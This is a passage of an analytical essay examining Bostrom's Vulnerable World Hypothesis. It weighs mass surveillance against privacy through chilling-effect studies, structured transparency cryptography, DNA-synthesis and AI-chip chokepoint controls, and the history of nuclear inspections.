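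In the policy summary of "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom writes that a general ability to deal with inventions like easily made nuclear weapons would require real-time worldwide surveillance, in some cases before the invention existed. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, he argues, it would be unacceptable for even one state to do without surveillance or an equally reliable safeguard, even if its constitution guaranteed privacy. He recommends starting with partial measures, such as closer oversight of biology laboratories, but notes that these address only some of the possible dangers. A permanent guarantee against mass-casualty attacks would have to cover weapons nobody has thought of yet, so it conflicts with privacy more sharply than ordinary security policy does.

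### Doubts about the premises

Nobody has shown that a "black ball" exists, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People often warn that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, planes or hacking, but the economist Robin Hanson writes in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2018) that he has not seen data showing such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 200 or 2,000 years ago. He also quotes Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of how lethal weapons are in theory. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but a nuclear weapon was only about as lethal per dollar as an AK-47 rifle, and heavier weapons need large support teams.

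These are good reasons to doubt a steady trend, but the hypothesis does not depend on one. In the easy-nukes story, the damage done by lone attackers would have stayed flat until somebody published the recipe. A reader of Hanson's blog added that thieves do not have to pay what a weapon cost to build. But if the record is flat, nobody can estimate the chance of a black ball from experience, so it is hard to know how much weight a pro tanto reason deserves. Hanson worries that extreme cases make bad law. It is very hard to weigh an unlikely disaster that calls for more government against an equally unlikely one that calls for less.

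The apocalyptic residual also includes people with different aims. Some terrorists use violence to get something, so a government may be able to bargain with or deter them. People who want destruction for its own sake are presumably much rarer, and may be worse at organising anything complicated. Bostrom mentions the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Neither came close to devastating civilisation, which suggests that the weapons were harder to make than they seem, that the groups were not very capable, or that existing countermeasures worked. Their failure is little reassurance if a future weapon is so easy that an incompetent loner could use it. It matters more for weapons that remain difficult to make, where police may only need to watch a few groups.

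Oppressive surveillance could also change the size of the residual by creating some of the attackers it is meant to catch. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, suggests that totalitarianism radicalises many of the people living under it. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth.

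A novel is weak evidence of how often this happens. But if surveillance doubled the number of attackers from 1,000 to 2,000, a system that stopped half of them would let through 1,000, as many as with no surveillance, while one that stopped 99% would let through only 20. The effect is therefore a stronger argument against mediocre surveillance than against the nearly perfect kind that Bostrom has in mind.

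Ćirković also proposes a map of possible technologies, like the "tech trees" in strategy games, that shows which inventions lead to which and where the dangers are. A car owner who knows nothing about engines might want a sensor on every part, but a good mechanic with a rough mental map can find the fault without one. Ćirković's complaint that Bostrom's urn makes invention look random is a little unfair, since Bostrom also imagines balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour, and recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. A map would help with dangers that people can foresee. But a good map of easy ways to kill millions would be dangerous to publish, which is Szilard's problem again, and the founders of a permanent floor could never be sure that the map was complete.

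Better defences, such as cheap vaccines and good masks against an engineered virus, might make surveillance unnecessary. One could even argue for speeding up invention in general, assuming that most dangers have an antidote and that faster progress shortens the wait for it. But a vaccine has to reach most of the world after it is discovered, while an attacker has to release a virus only once, in one place. Bostrom's definition also weakens this reply, because an invention counts as a black ball only if civilisation's ordinary defences would probably fail against it. The disagreement is therefore about whether any such invention exists, and it would be rash to promise permanent safety on the assumption that none does.

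### False alarms

Even if the premises are true, a monitoring system has to find very few attackers among a great many innocent people. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and that the system flags 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 attackers and about 8 million innocent people. Despite the low error rates, a flagged person would have only about a 1 in 8,000 chance of being an attacker, because innocent people outnumber attackers by 8 million to one.

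Bostrom thinks that after a few great cities were destroyed, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. The system in this example flags about 80 times as many innocent people per plotter. To match Bostrom's ratio, it could flag only about 1 innocent person in 80,000.

The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. In the panopticon, an officer would look at the recording and usually do nothing more. If there were 8 million false alarms a day and each took ten minutes to check, about 170,000 officers working eight-hour shifts could check them all, which is not many for a worldwide system. But if the errors fell on people at random, about three in ten people would have an officer look through their recordings at least once a year. In practice, the system would probably flag the same people repeatedly because their work or habits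 are unusual.

Further checks could reduce the numbers dramatically. Here is what happens if everyone who fails one test takes another with the same error rates, and the errors are independent:

| Tests failed | Attackers still flagged | Attackers missed | Innocent people still flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 990 | 10 | 8,000,000 |
| Two | 980 | 20 | 8,000 |
| Three | 970 | 30 | 8 |

Real errors would not be independent. A microbiologist with a laboratory at home may look suspicious to every test for the same reason. The extra tests also let more attackers escape. Missing 30 attackers who could each destroy one city would be terrible, but most cities would survive, whereas missing even one would be too many if each could start a pandemic that killed billions. To have a 99% chance of catching all 1,000, the system could have no more than about a 1 in 100,000 chance of missing each attacker.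 Its operators could get closer to this by flagging people on weaker evidence, but that would increase false alarms again.

AI makes it possible to run such a system. In The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the computer scientist David Bader says that building profiles of millions of Americans from billions of data points used to be computationally impractical, and that AI has made it trivial. AI can also combine many weak signs, such as a purchase, a search and repeated late nights in the garage. This should reduce both false alarms and missed attackers, as long as attackers behave differently from everyone else. It will not help detect an attacker who behaves exactly like a home brewer until the last step.

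It would also be hard to verify the 99% figure. There have been very few attackers of this kind to learn from, so developers would have to rely on staged plots, and real plotters would study the system and adapt.

### What watching does to behaviour

On most days the system would report nothing about most people. Whether it would still harm them depends partly on what privacy is for. Privacy lets people try out ideas and ways of living before defending them in public. It also protects dissent, because opponents of a government need to meet and argue among themselves before they are strong enough to act openly. A society with a permanent floor would depend on dissenters to notice when one of its guarantees had gone wrong.

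Lawyers call it a "chilling effect" when fear of the consequences deters people from doing something lawful. According to the Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical*, US courts long treated such effects as speculative, and the scholar behind the leading theory conceded in 1978 that the theory's assumptions about behaviour were probably unprovable. A chance to measure these effects came in June 2013, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed that the agency was collecting enormous amounts of internet data.

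The legal scholar Jonathon Penney (2016) examined traffic from January 2012 to August 2014 to 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects such as dirty bombs and suicide attacks, chosen from a list of terrorism keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security uses to monitor social media. Average monthly views fell 19% after the surveillance revelations of June 2013, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million. Penney also fitted a trend line with a break at that month and estimated that views fell immediately by more than 30%.

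Penney repeated the analysis without the Hamas article's data because wars in Gaza had sent huge numbers of readers to it in two of the months. In this second analysis, views dropped immediately by just under 25%, and what had been a rise of about 41,000 views a month became a fall of about 26,000 a month. The sudden drop is fairly convincing because both analyses show it. The evidence for a lasting decline is weaker because the decline appears only without the Hamas data. Penney also compared the articles with less sensitive ones, but he had no true control group, because the revelations could have affected anyone online.

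An experiment in Switzerland comes closer to isolating the cause. Festic, Büchi and colleagues sent 827 internet users 19 prompts over six weeks (*Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication*, 2026). Each prompt contained a notification and a news article on a sensitive subject, and the researchers randomly varied whether these mentioned data collection. For example, some participants read about abortion bans in US states, while others read about women who deleted period-tracking apps because of the bans.

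When the material mentioned data collection, people's comfort with sharing an opinion online fell by 0.17 points on a five-point scale. Their odds of feeling comfortable fell by 13% for searching for information and by 23% for disclosing something personal. But people who had seen more of this material over the six weeks were not consistently less comfortable than those who had seen less. The two versions of an article also told somewhat different stories, so data collection may not explain the whole drop in comfort. Festic and colleagues also list earlier studies with weak or null results, including a Hong Kong survey in which the national security law had no direct effect on political expression on Facebook.

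*Digital Surveillance and Self-Censorship in Autocracies* (Karpa, 2026) examines a country where people have more to fear, Kazakhstan, whose government has repeatedly deployed mass surveillance of internet traffic. In November 2023, Karpa surveyed 5,025 people there. Before the political questions, some respondents read a reminder that the government could access information about their online activity. This reduced the share of sensitive questions that people answered by 3.3 percentage points. The reminder mainly deterred better-informed people, with a drop of 6.1 points among those who followed foreign media and only 0.9 points among the rest.

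These effects are small, but the experiments tested only reminders, and all the participants, including the control groups, already lived with data collection. Nobody has measured how wearing a camera all day affects people, but it would probably affect them at least as much as a news article does. Counting the people who stay silent may also miss some of the harm. Penney and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue in *Chilling Effects* (2026) that fear also makes people conform in what they say and do, which can change a society without any popular mandate.

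A defender of the panopticon could reply that a machine that reports almost nothing is more like an airport scanner than a guard who opens every bag. That would reduce one harm, since strangers would see much less of people's private lives. But people might still fear that the machine would misread them, and a promise of privacy may not reassure them. Karpa told another group of respondents that encryption protected their answers, and this had no detectable effect. A promise might work better in a country where people trust their government. Even there, people would depend on whoever decides what the machine reports, so they would lose some of the republican freedom described earlier even if it never reported them.

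### Turnkey totalitarianism

Bostrom points out that a society might have only days or hours between learning of a black ball and having to stop people from using it, while a reliable monitoring system would take years to build. He therefore considers building the system in advance and leaving most of its powers unused. He acknowledges that this would create a risk of "turnkey totalitarianism", in which a later government could control everybody just by switching the system on. He quotes a writer who imagined cameras in every home that the police could activate only with a warrant. The police might respect that rule for many years, but the cameras would be hard to remove if worse people came to power.

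Officials could easily redirect the panopticon. The cameras and microphones would already be in place, so they would only have to change what the software looked for, perhaps from someone growing a pathogen to someone organising a strike. Bostrom's argument supports suppressing only the few acts that almost everyone condemns. But he also expects the system to pay for itself by reducing ordinary crime, so it would have a second use from the beginning. Officers would spend nearly all their time on that use, because crimes happen every day and black-ball technologies may never appear. The monitoring service would also attract people who wanted to abuse it.

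Recent events in the United States show how data collected for one purpose can be used for another. In *Digital Threat Modeling Under Authoritarianism* (2025), Schneier notes that Americans have to give the government tax returns, benefit applications and other sensitive records, and that in the past the government largely obeyed the laws against combining them. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency took data from federal agencies, the company Palantir merged streams of government data into a single system, and immigration officers used social media posts as a reason to refuse entry. Schneier adds that mistakes can serve an authoritarian government, because everyone has a reason to be afraid if officers sometimes arrest innocent people.

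Police have also used surveillance tools against protesters. Penney describes one case in *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*. In August 2020, dozens of New York police officers surrounded the home of Derrick Ingram, a Black Lives Matter activist, apparently because he had used a megaphone at a protest. They carried a facial recognition report with a photograph from his Instagram account. The charges against him did not stand, but he has since moderated his activism and withdrawn from social events.

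In 2026 the US Department of War and the AI company Anthropic openly disputed the use of AI for domestic surveillance. Anthropic's contract with the department prohibited using its model Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In January the department asked AI companies for access without restrictions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why Anthropic is suing the Pentagon* (2026). Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reported that by February the department was pressing four leading companies to permit "all lawful purposes". Anthropic refused, the department classified it as a "supply chain risk", and Anthropic sued. In May the department announced agreements with eight other companies for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks, according to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*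 (2026).

This shows that the department was willing to fight over a contractual ban on using AI to watch the whole population, but it is not evidence that the department has done so. A promise to stay within the law adds little protection because, as Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) points out, few US laws limit what the government can do with AI. In a court filing that March, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Center for Democracy and Technology argued that existing law is inadequate. They warned that applying AI to the government's immense datasets can invade privacy, chill speech and make discriminatory profiling easier.

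Bostrom's first answer to the danger of misuse is structured transparency, which here would mean that several independent parties had to approve each use of the system and that officials saw only what they needed. His second is that a careful project begun in calm times might prevent a reckless one begun in panic, and so reduce the overall risk of totalitarianism. He adds that even a net increase in that risk might be worth accepting for protection against black balls.

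The argument about panic is good if mass surveillance is coming anyway, but much weaker if a society could still do without it. It also depends on the careful system keeping its safeguards once the panic began. The American limits on combining government data mostly held until 2025, then gave way within months, without any attack on the scale Bostrom imagines. The safeguards on a permanent system would have to survive every future government, including one that takes office just after an attack.

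## Narrower controls: limited disclosure and chokepoints

A society could use much less monitoring than Bostrom's panopticon. It could build systems that reveal only the answer to an agreed question, which is the aim of the structured transparency that Bostrom suggested as a safeguard. Or it could look for a chokepoint, a scarce input or step that a dangerous project cannot avoid, and monitor that instead of people. Either approach would reduce the privacy that people have to give up for permanent protection, but it is much less clear that either could last.

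### Answering one question and no others

Suppose a police officer wants to know whether a bag contains a bomb. Without equipment, the officer can open the bag and see everything in it, or leave it closed and learn nothing. With a perfectly accurate sniffer dog, the officer learns only whether there is a bomb. The owner can watch the search and hear whether the dog barks, so the officer cannot easily lie about the result. Garfinkel (2018), a researcher in AI governance, used this example to argue that better technology can reduce how much privacy people lose for security. Without denying the trade-off, he complained that people spend their time arguing over how much privacy to give up when they could be looking for technology that lets them give up less.

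Garfinkel expected automation to help. Software can examine data so that no person has to, and it can blur faces before an officer watches a recording. One program is easier to audit than thousands of officers, and its error rate is easier to measure. Automation also makes it less likely that staff will spy on former partners, a practice common enough at the US National Security Agency that staff called it "LoveInt". But a program that every police force uses will repeat its mistakes everywhere, and whoever controls it no longer needs the cooperation of officers who might refuse an order.

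Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, set out the general theory, with Garfinkel as one of the co-authors. A system has structured transparency to the extent that it enforces predetermined rules about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. They break this down into five properties:

- Input privacy: whoever processes the information cannot read it. A postal service can deliver a sealed letter without learning what is inside.
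- Output privacy: whoever receives the result cannot work backwards to the information behind it. A hospital that publishes the average weight of each day's newborns fails this test on a day with one birth.
- Input verification: the recipient can check where the information came from. A signature shows who approved a document.
- Output verification: somebody can check that the processing was correct. An auditor can confirm that a company's payroll followed the tax rules.
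- Flow governance: nobody can change how the information is used without the agreement of those with a say in it. Some safe-deposit boxes open only with several people's keys.

Without special technology, privacy and verification often conflict. A customer who shows a driving licence to enter a bar reveals a name and address as well as an age, but a date of birth cut out of the licence would not prove the customer's age. Audits have the same problem on a larger scale, and the auditor becomes one more person who could misuse the data. Cryptography can remove much of this conflict, although Trask and colleagues concede that no tool can fully control what people do with information once they have a copy.

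### What the cryptography can hide

Secure multiparty computation lets several parties calculate something from their combined data without showing one another the data. Suppose three colleagues want to know their average salary. Each splits their salary into three random-looking numbers that add up to it, keeps one, and gives one to each colleague. Each then adds up the three numbers they now hold and announces the result. The three results add up to the total of the salaries, which they divide by three to get the average, and nobody has seen anyone else's salary. But the method doesn't hide what can be worked out from the answer. Any two of the colleagues could together subtract their salaries from the total to find the third.

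A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, you can prove to a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours. The friend hides the balls, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again, and you say whether they were swapped. If the balls were identical, you would have about a one in a million chance of being right 20 times in a row. The friend becomes convinced that the balls differ but never learns which colour either one is. Garfinkel reports that Joshua Kroll showed in 2016 how an agency could use such proofs to assure the public that it was still following an approved procedure, without publishing the details. Such a proof cannot show that the data going into the procedure were true.

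Differential privacy protects individuals in published statistics by adding randomness. For example, a survey might ask people whether they have ever taken an illegal drug, and tell them to toss a coin before answering. If it lands heads, they tell the truth, and if it lands tails, they toss again and say yes for heads and no for tails. Any single yes may be due to the coin, but if 40% say yes, the researchers can estimate that about 30% have taken the drug. Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's data changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e to the power ε, so a smaller ε means more privacy. The protection weakens as more questions are answered about the same people. At ε = 0.1 per question, the factor is about 1.1 for one question, but it can reach e to the power 10, or about 22,000, for 100 questions. Differential privacy can help track an epidemic,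 but it is no use for finding an attacker because it makes each individual almost impossible to pick out.

These tools are also slow. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) reports that many of them could in theory carry out any computation on hidden data, but that the field still lacked the general-purpose software needed for widespread use. An answer that reveals little today may also reveal more later. The online essay *Intelligence Dissolves Privacy* points out that public records have many non-obvious implications, and that greater intelligence will uncover more of them.

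### One search from start to finish

Garfinkel describes how police might look for someone who has robbed three banks. Traditionally, they collect the records of the phone towers near all three, which cover tens of thousands of people, and see who appears every time. A 2014 paper showed how police could get only the names that appear on every list.

A similar search could look for someone who is gathering ingredients for a weapon. Suppose two chemicals are harmless apart and dangerous together, and a different company sells each. Last year 40,000 people bought one and 25,000 bought the other. One way to run the search is as follows:

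1. Investigators ask a court to approve a single question: who bought both chemicals in the past year? The court allows them at most 20 names.
2. Each company turns every customer's identity number into a code, using a secret key of its own. This works like raising a number to a secret power, in a kind of arithmetic that nobody can practically reverse without the key.
3. The companies exchange their coded lists, and each scrambles the other's list again with its own key. The order makes no difference, just as (5³)⁷ equals (5⁷)³, so anyone who bought from both companies ends up with the same double code on both lists.
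4. Each company shuffles the list it has just scrambled and sends it to the investigators. They find 12 codes that appear on both lists but cannot tell whose they are.
5. Because 12 is within the limit, the second company removes its scrambling from those codes. The first company can then recognise them and give the investigators the 12 names.

The investigators learn 12 names instead of nearly 65,000. They also learn how long each list is, and the first company learns that 12 of its customers have attracted attention. Most or all of the 12 are probably innocent, as with the false alarms discussed earlier. The search will miss anyone who had a friend buy one of the chemicals.

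### Where trust remains

The same steps would find everybody who attended two protests. The cryptography protects people who are not on both lists, but it does not determine whether the lists should be compared at all. Trask and colleagues call the tools "morally agnostic" and warn that a system may enforce a flow of information that is ideal for its designers and bad for everybody else.

Somebody also has the authority to change the question after the public has accepted it. A society can divide this power by giving several people keys and requiring all of them to approve a change. If each of five keyholders had an independent 10% chance of being corrupt, the chance that all five were would be 1 in 100,000. But a government that appoints all five can corrupt them together, and requiring all five to approve lets any one of them block a search during a real emergency.

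Someone has to check both the code and the data. A company could add extra names to its list to learn whether those people were its rival's customers. Zero-knowledge proofs let outsiders confirm that a program is running as approved, but most citizens could not follow the proof, so they would have to trust experts. This is still better than trusting the police to oversee themselves, because experts from rival parties or foreign universities could check the same proof.

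The hardest problem for a permanent guarantee is that nobody can write a narrow question about a weapon nobody has imagined. Eric Drexler, the engineer who proposed the name "structured transparency", suggests a way round this in *Security without Dystopia*. AI systems would follow any clue through rich sources of data inside a sealed environment, but report only specific kinds of threat. Human investigators could make a limited number of queries about particular cases, and strong evidence would allow them to make more, as with a subpoena. This "query budget" could stop officials from using the system to watch the whole population. But it would not stop anyone from collecting the data, so a government that broke into the sealed environment would have the turnkey system Bostrom worries about. Drexler lists complexity, reliability and trust as problems that get harder as such systems grow.

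Drexler's case for limited disclosure is more persuasive between states than between a government and its citizens. Even enemies can gain by showing each other selected facts, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they left missile silos open to each other's satellites. But inspections can also expose weapon designs and trade secrets, which Garfinkel notes gives states a reason to refuse them. Drexler hopes that more precise ways of revealing information would make more such agreements possible, and so ease the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive preparations look to its rival like plans for an attack. Each state can also bring its own experts and leave the agreement if the other cheats, and a citizen usually can't do either with a government.

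### Watching things instead of people

One way to prevent the misuse of data about people is not to collect it. In *Surveil things, not people*, the AI researcher Christiano (2018) starts from a worry similar to Bostrom's, that one person's share of humanity's resources might someday be enough to destroy the world easily. He proposes watching dangerous things instead of people. In the earlier example of the household fabricator, inspectors who could track one rare ingredient would not need to look inside anyone's home.

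Chokepoint controls work best on an item that is impossible to do without, comes from few suppliers, and has few innocent users. Synthetic DNA and advanced AI chips are two of the most promising candidates, and governments tightened controls on both in November 2026.

### DNA synthesis

Biologists often order DNA from companies that make whatever sequence the customer specifies. Someone who wanted to build a dangerous virus from scratch would need such DNA too. To screen an order, the supplier uses software to compare it with a list of "sequences of concern", stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins, and checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, the supplier can investigate, refuse the order and report it.

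This screening affects the privacy of laboratories and almost no one else's. The cryptography described above could in principle reduce their loss of privacy by checking an order against the list without revealing the customer's design or the dangerous sequences.

Screening of synthetic DNA orders was voluntary in the United States for years. On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a policy that requires anyone with federal life sciences funding to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that suppliers must screen every order above a short minimum length, using software verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and keep records for at least eight years. Offenders can lose their funding immediately and be barred from receiving more for up to five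 years. The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that print DNA inside a laboratory. Except for limited offline use, these may run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

The main gap is that privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen. Bills in both chambers of Congress could extend screening to the whole market, but neither had passed by mid-November. A later administration could also revise the policy, and NIST's work on it depends on funding that Congress may not provide. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, by the journalist 王 (2026), reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt welcomed the policy because it will make misuse harder, but thinks determined attackers could still find ways around it. The biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall noted that the policy leaves many older benchtop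 machines in use, because it encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require them to.

Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, describes parallel efforts on synthesis screening in the United Kingdom, the European Union and New Zealand. She thinks American rules could spread without a treaty, because foreign suppliers want access to American customers. The rules would still not reach suppliers that sell only in other countries.

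Even a supplier that screens carefully may miss a dangerous order. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* warns that motivated attackers can use AI biological design tools to evade screening. Google DeepMind has developed a proof of concept that hides a watermark in AI-designed proteins without spoiling their function, so that suppliers could trace them to a known tool. This would help only with tools whose makers add the watermark. Under the new American policy, NIST itself will also test whether screeners and suppliers can catch disguised orders.

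Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, set a goal for 2030 that more than 80% of suppliers screen orders and customers, and that 90% of suppliers recognise sequences of concern in realistic tests. If 80% screened, and nine in ten of those caught a dangerous order, an attacker who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time. An attacker who knew which suppliers did not screen could avoid screening by ordering from one of them, so Monrad and colleagues also want enough secrecy to stop attackers from finding out. Stopping 72% of attacks would be a large improvement but far from a guarantee, which matters particularly if one success could kill millions.

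### AI chips

Training an advanced AI system takes thousands of specialised chips, and only a few companies can make them. A government worried about what such systems could do can therefore license sales of the chips and track where they go, without monitoring what people do on ordinary computers.

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips since October 2022, largely to limit the computing power available to Chinese companies. But a company can use chips it doesn't own by renting time on them in another country's data centre. In a press release (BIS (2026)), the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave this as its reason for a new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026.

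Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains the details. Anyone who exports or passes on advanced chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold is roughly 760 of them. Data centres that share work across a network count as one, which makes it harder to avoid the threshold by splitting up. Data centres already serving such customers have 90 days to get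 a licence. Because of the risk that chips will be diverted, the rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for many US-owned buyers.

The rule is meant to preserve an American advantage over China, so it is not a test of whether chip controls can prevent mass-casualty attacks. But it shows how controls on chips can lead to controls on the people who use them. The government first monitored chip shipments. To stop people from renting the chips, it now needs data centres to know who their customers are and who owns those customers. To find out what the customers were computing, it would have to inspect their work, perhaps with the tools of structured transparency.

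Chip controls also depend on large training runs staying in large data centres. A commenter on the forum post *No, No One Is Actually Proposing a Global Surveillance State* argues that monitoring data centres would fail if developers learned to train models efficiently on scattered computers connected over the internet. The commenter expects governments would then respond with more invasive monitoring.

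### How long a chokepoint lasts

A chokepoint stops working once the scarce thing becomes cheap, which may happen quickly for AI. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) summarises an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of achieving a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year, which would be about 2,200-fold over three years. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, a newer model could do it for 0.04 cents.

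This cost covers running an existing model but not training one, which takes far more computing power at once. The benchmarks covered mathematics, science and games of skill, and nobody has shown that the cost of help with a weapon falls at the same rate. But a chokepoint on training only has to fail once, because if someone steals or publishes a dangerous model, other people can copy it for almost nothing. The cost of running it then determines who can use it. If misusing the model took $10 million of computing at first, it would take about $4,500 three years later at Epoch's rate.

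The same trend makes a fixed threshold, like the one in the American rule, less effective over time. Suppose that running a dangerous model takes 760 H100 chips, and that this number falls 13-fold a year. After a year 58 chips would be enough, and after two years four or five. Part of the fall in cost comes from cheaper chips, so the number needed would fall more slowly than this. Even so, a regulator that wanted to keep the model out of reach would have to require licenses for smaller and smaller purchases, and eventually track home computers.

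The rate of decline matters much more than the starting cost. Suppose that a project costs $100 million today and that the chokepoint fails when the cost reaches $10,000, which a great many individuals could afford:

| How fast the cost falls | Years until the chokepoint fails |
|---|---|
| 1.1-fold a year | 97 |
| 2-fold a year | 13 |
| 13-fold a year | 3.6 |

If the project had cost $1 billion instead, costs falling 13-fold a year would have erased the difference in less than a year. No chokepoint in the table is permanent. A permanent one would need a cost that stops falling while a small group still can't afford it, perhaps because the laws of physics require a large plant or a great deal of energy. Nobody knows of such a limit for synthesising DNA or running AI.

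### When wide monitoring returns

Cheapness is only one way for narrow controls to fail. They also fail if any of these conditions holds:

- Attackers have another route. Gronvall points out that there are many ways to modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch, so perfect screening would still leave some of them open.
- The scarce thing is information. Governments can recall a machine, but not a recipe or an AI model once people have copied it.
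- A country with the necessary technology stays outside the system and supplies anyone who asks.
- Almost everyone uses the controlled item for ordinary purposes, in which case tracking it means tracking almost everyone.
- Nobody knows what to watch, because the weapon is new.

A society in this position could still improve its defences. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against natural pandemics. But if defences are also too weak, and preventing every attack is still an absolute requirement, the only option left is to monitor people widely. Structured transparency could then limit what officials learn from the monitoring, but the sensors would still be everywhere.

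A chokepoint might last less than four years, which strengthens Bostrom's case for building a wide monitoring system in advance. A government that took the guarantee literally would have a reason to start building that system while the chokepoint still worked.

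## Nuclear inspections as a precedent for giving up freedom

Making a nuclear weapon has always required enriched uranium or plutonium. Producing either takes uranium ore and a large plant, so inspectors can track the material and leave almost everyone alone. Several proposals for controlling advanced AI copy this system of inspections. But governments accepted inspections only after rejecting a much stronger plan, and they kept the right to withdraw.

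### What was refused in 1946

In January 1946 a committee of the US State Department asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. Their answer was *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), better known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report. They first considered having nations promise not to build bombs and sending inspectors to check, but concluded unanimously that this would fail. Making fuel for power stations and making explosive for bombs are largely the same activity, so inspectors would have to judge what a nation intended to do with its plants.

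The consultants also thought that such inspections would be intolerable. A single plant for enriching uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would question people of every rank and keep track of where scientists, and probably students, were working. Foreigners would pry into industrial secrets, which Americans would resent as much as anyone. The work would be too dreary to attract the experts it needed, and inspectors could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of.

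They proposed instead that an international authority run the dangerous activities itself, from uranium supply to the production of bomb material, and leave other research as free as possible. Inspectors would then have a much easier job, because any enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be a violation, whatever its owner intended. States would lose control of an entire industry, but scientists would need less monitoring.

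The financier Bernard Baruch presented a version of this plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. According to a history from OSTI, the US Department of Energy's information office, his one major change was to add enforcement, which the consultants had deliberately left out to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he listed five offences, including possessing a bomb and interfering with the authority's work, and insisted that no great power could use its Security Council veto to block punishment. He argued that there would be no time for long debates, because a country that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. Only the authority could research atomic explosives. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones, but only once the controls were working.

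Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a permanent ban under which states would destroy all atomic weapons within three months of ratification and punish their own violators. Goldschmidt, in *A forerunner of the NPT?*, describes this as unilateral American disarmament with no means of checking that anyone else complied. He had been scientific adviser to the French delegation and thought the two positions irreconcilable from the start. The Americans, who had about half a dozen bombs, wanted the Soviet Union opened to foreigners before giving up the bombs. The Soviets relied on keeping their factories' locations secret to protect them from those bombs. They particularly disliked losing the veto, which had been a condition of their joining the United Nations.

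On 30 December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American principles by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

In June 1947 the Soviets proposed a system closer to today's, in which countries would keep their mines and plants and an international commission would inspect them periodically. Goldschmidt thinks that a treaty on these lines, agreed while only one country had the bomb, could have considerably slowed or even prevented the arms race. The Soviet archives make this harder to believe. Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* shows that Stalin approved proposals for international control in November 1946, but he had launched a crash programme to build a bomb more than a year earlier. Gromyko later said he was certain that Stalin would not have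 given it up.

### The bargain that states accepted

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) opened for signature in 1968 and took effect in 1970. It lets the five countries that had tested a nuclear bomb before 1967 keep their weapons, in return for a promise to negotiate disarmament in good faith. The other parties promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). All parties may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes.

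Since the plants remain in national hands, inspectors face the problem that Barnard and colleagues described. The IAEA deals with it mainly by accounting. A state declares all its nuclear material, inspectors measure it and install seals and cameras, and on later visits they compare the material present with the records. They are looking for the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly the amount needed for a first bomb, which is 8 kg for plutonium.

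Inspectors also have to notice missing material in time. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* quotes the agency's rule that detection should take about as long as a state would need to turn stolen material into bomb components, assuming the state had already prepared everything else.

Accounting is less reliable at large plants. If a plant processes 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Seals and cameras help, but this accounting doesn't cover material or plants that a state has never declared.

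### Four cases

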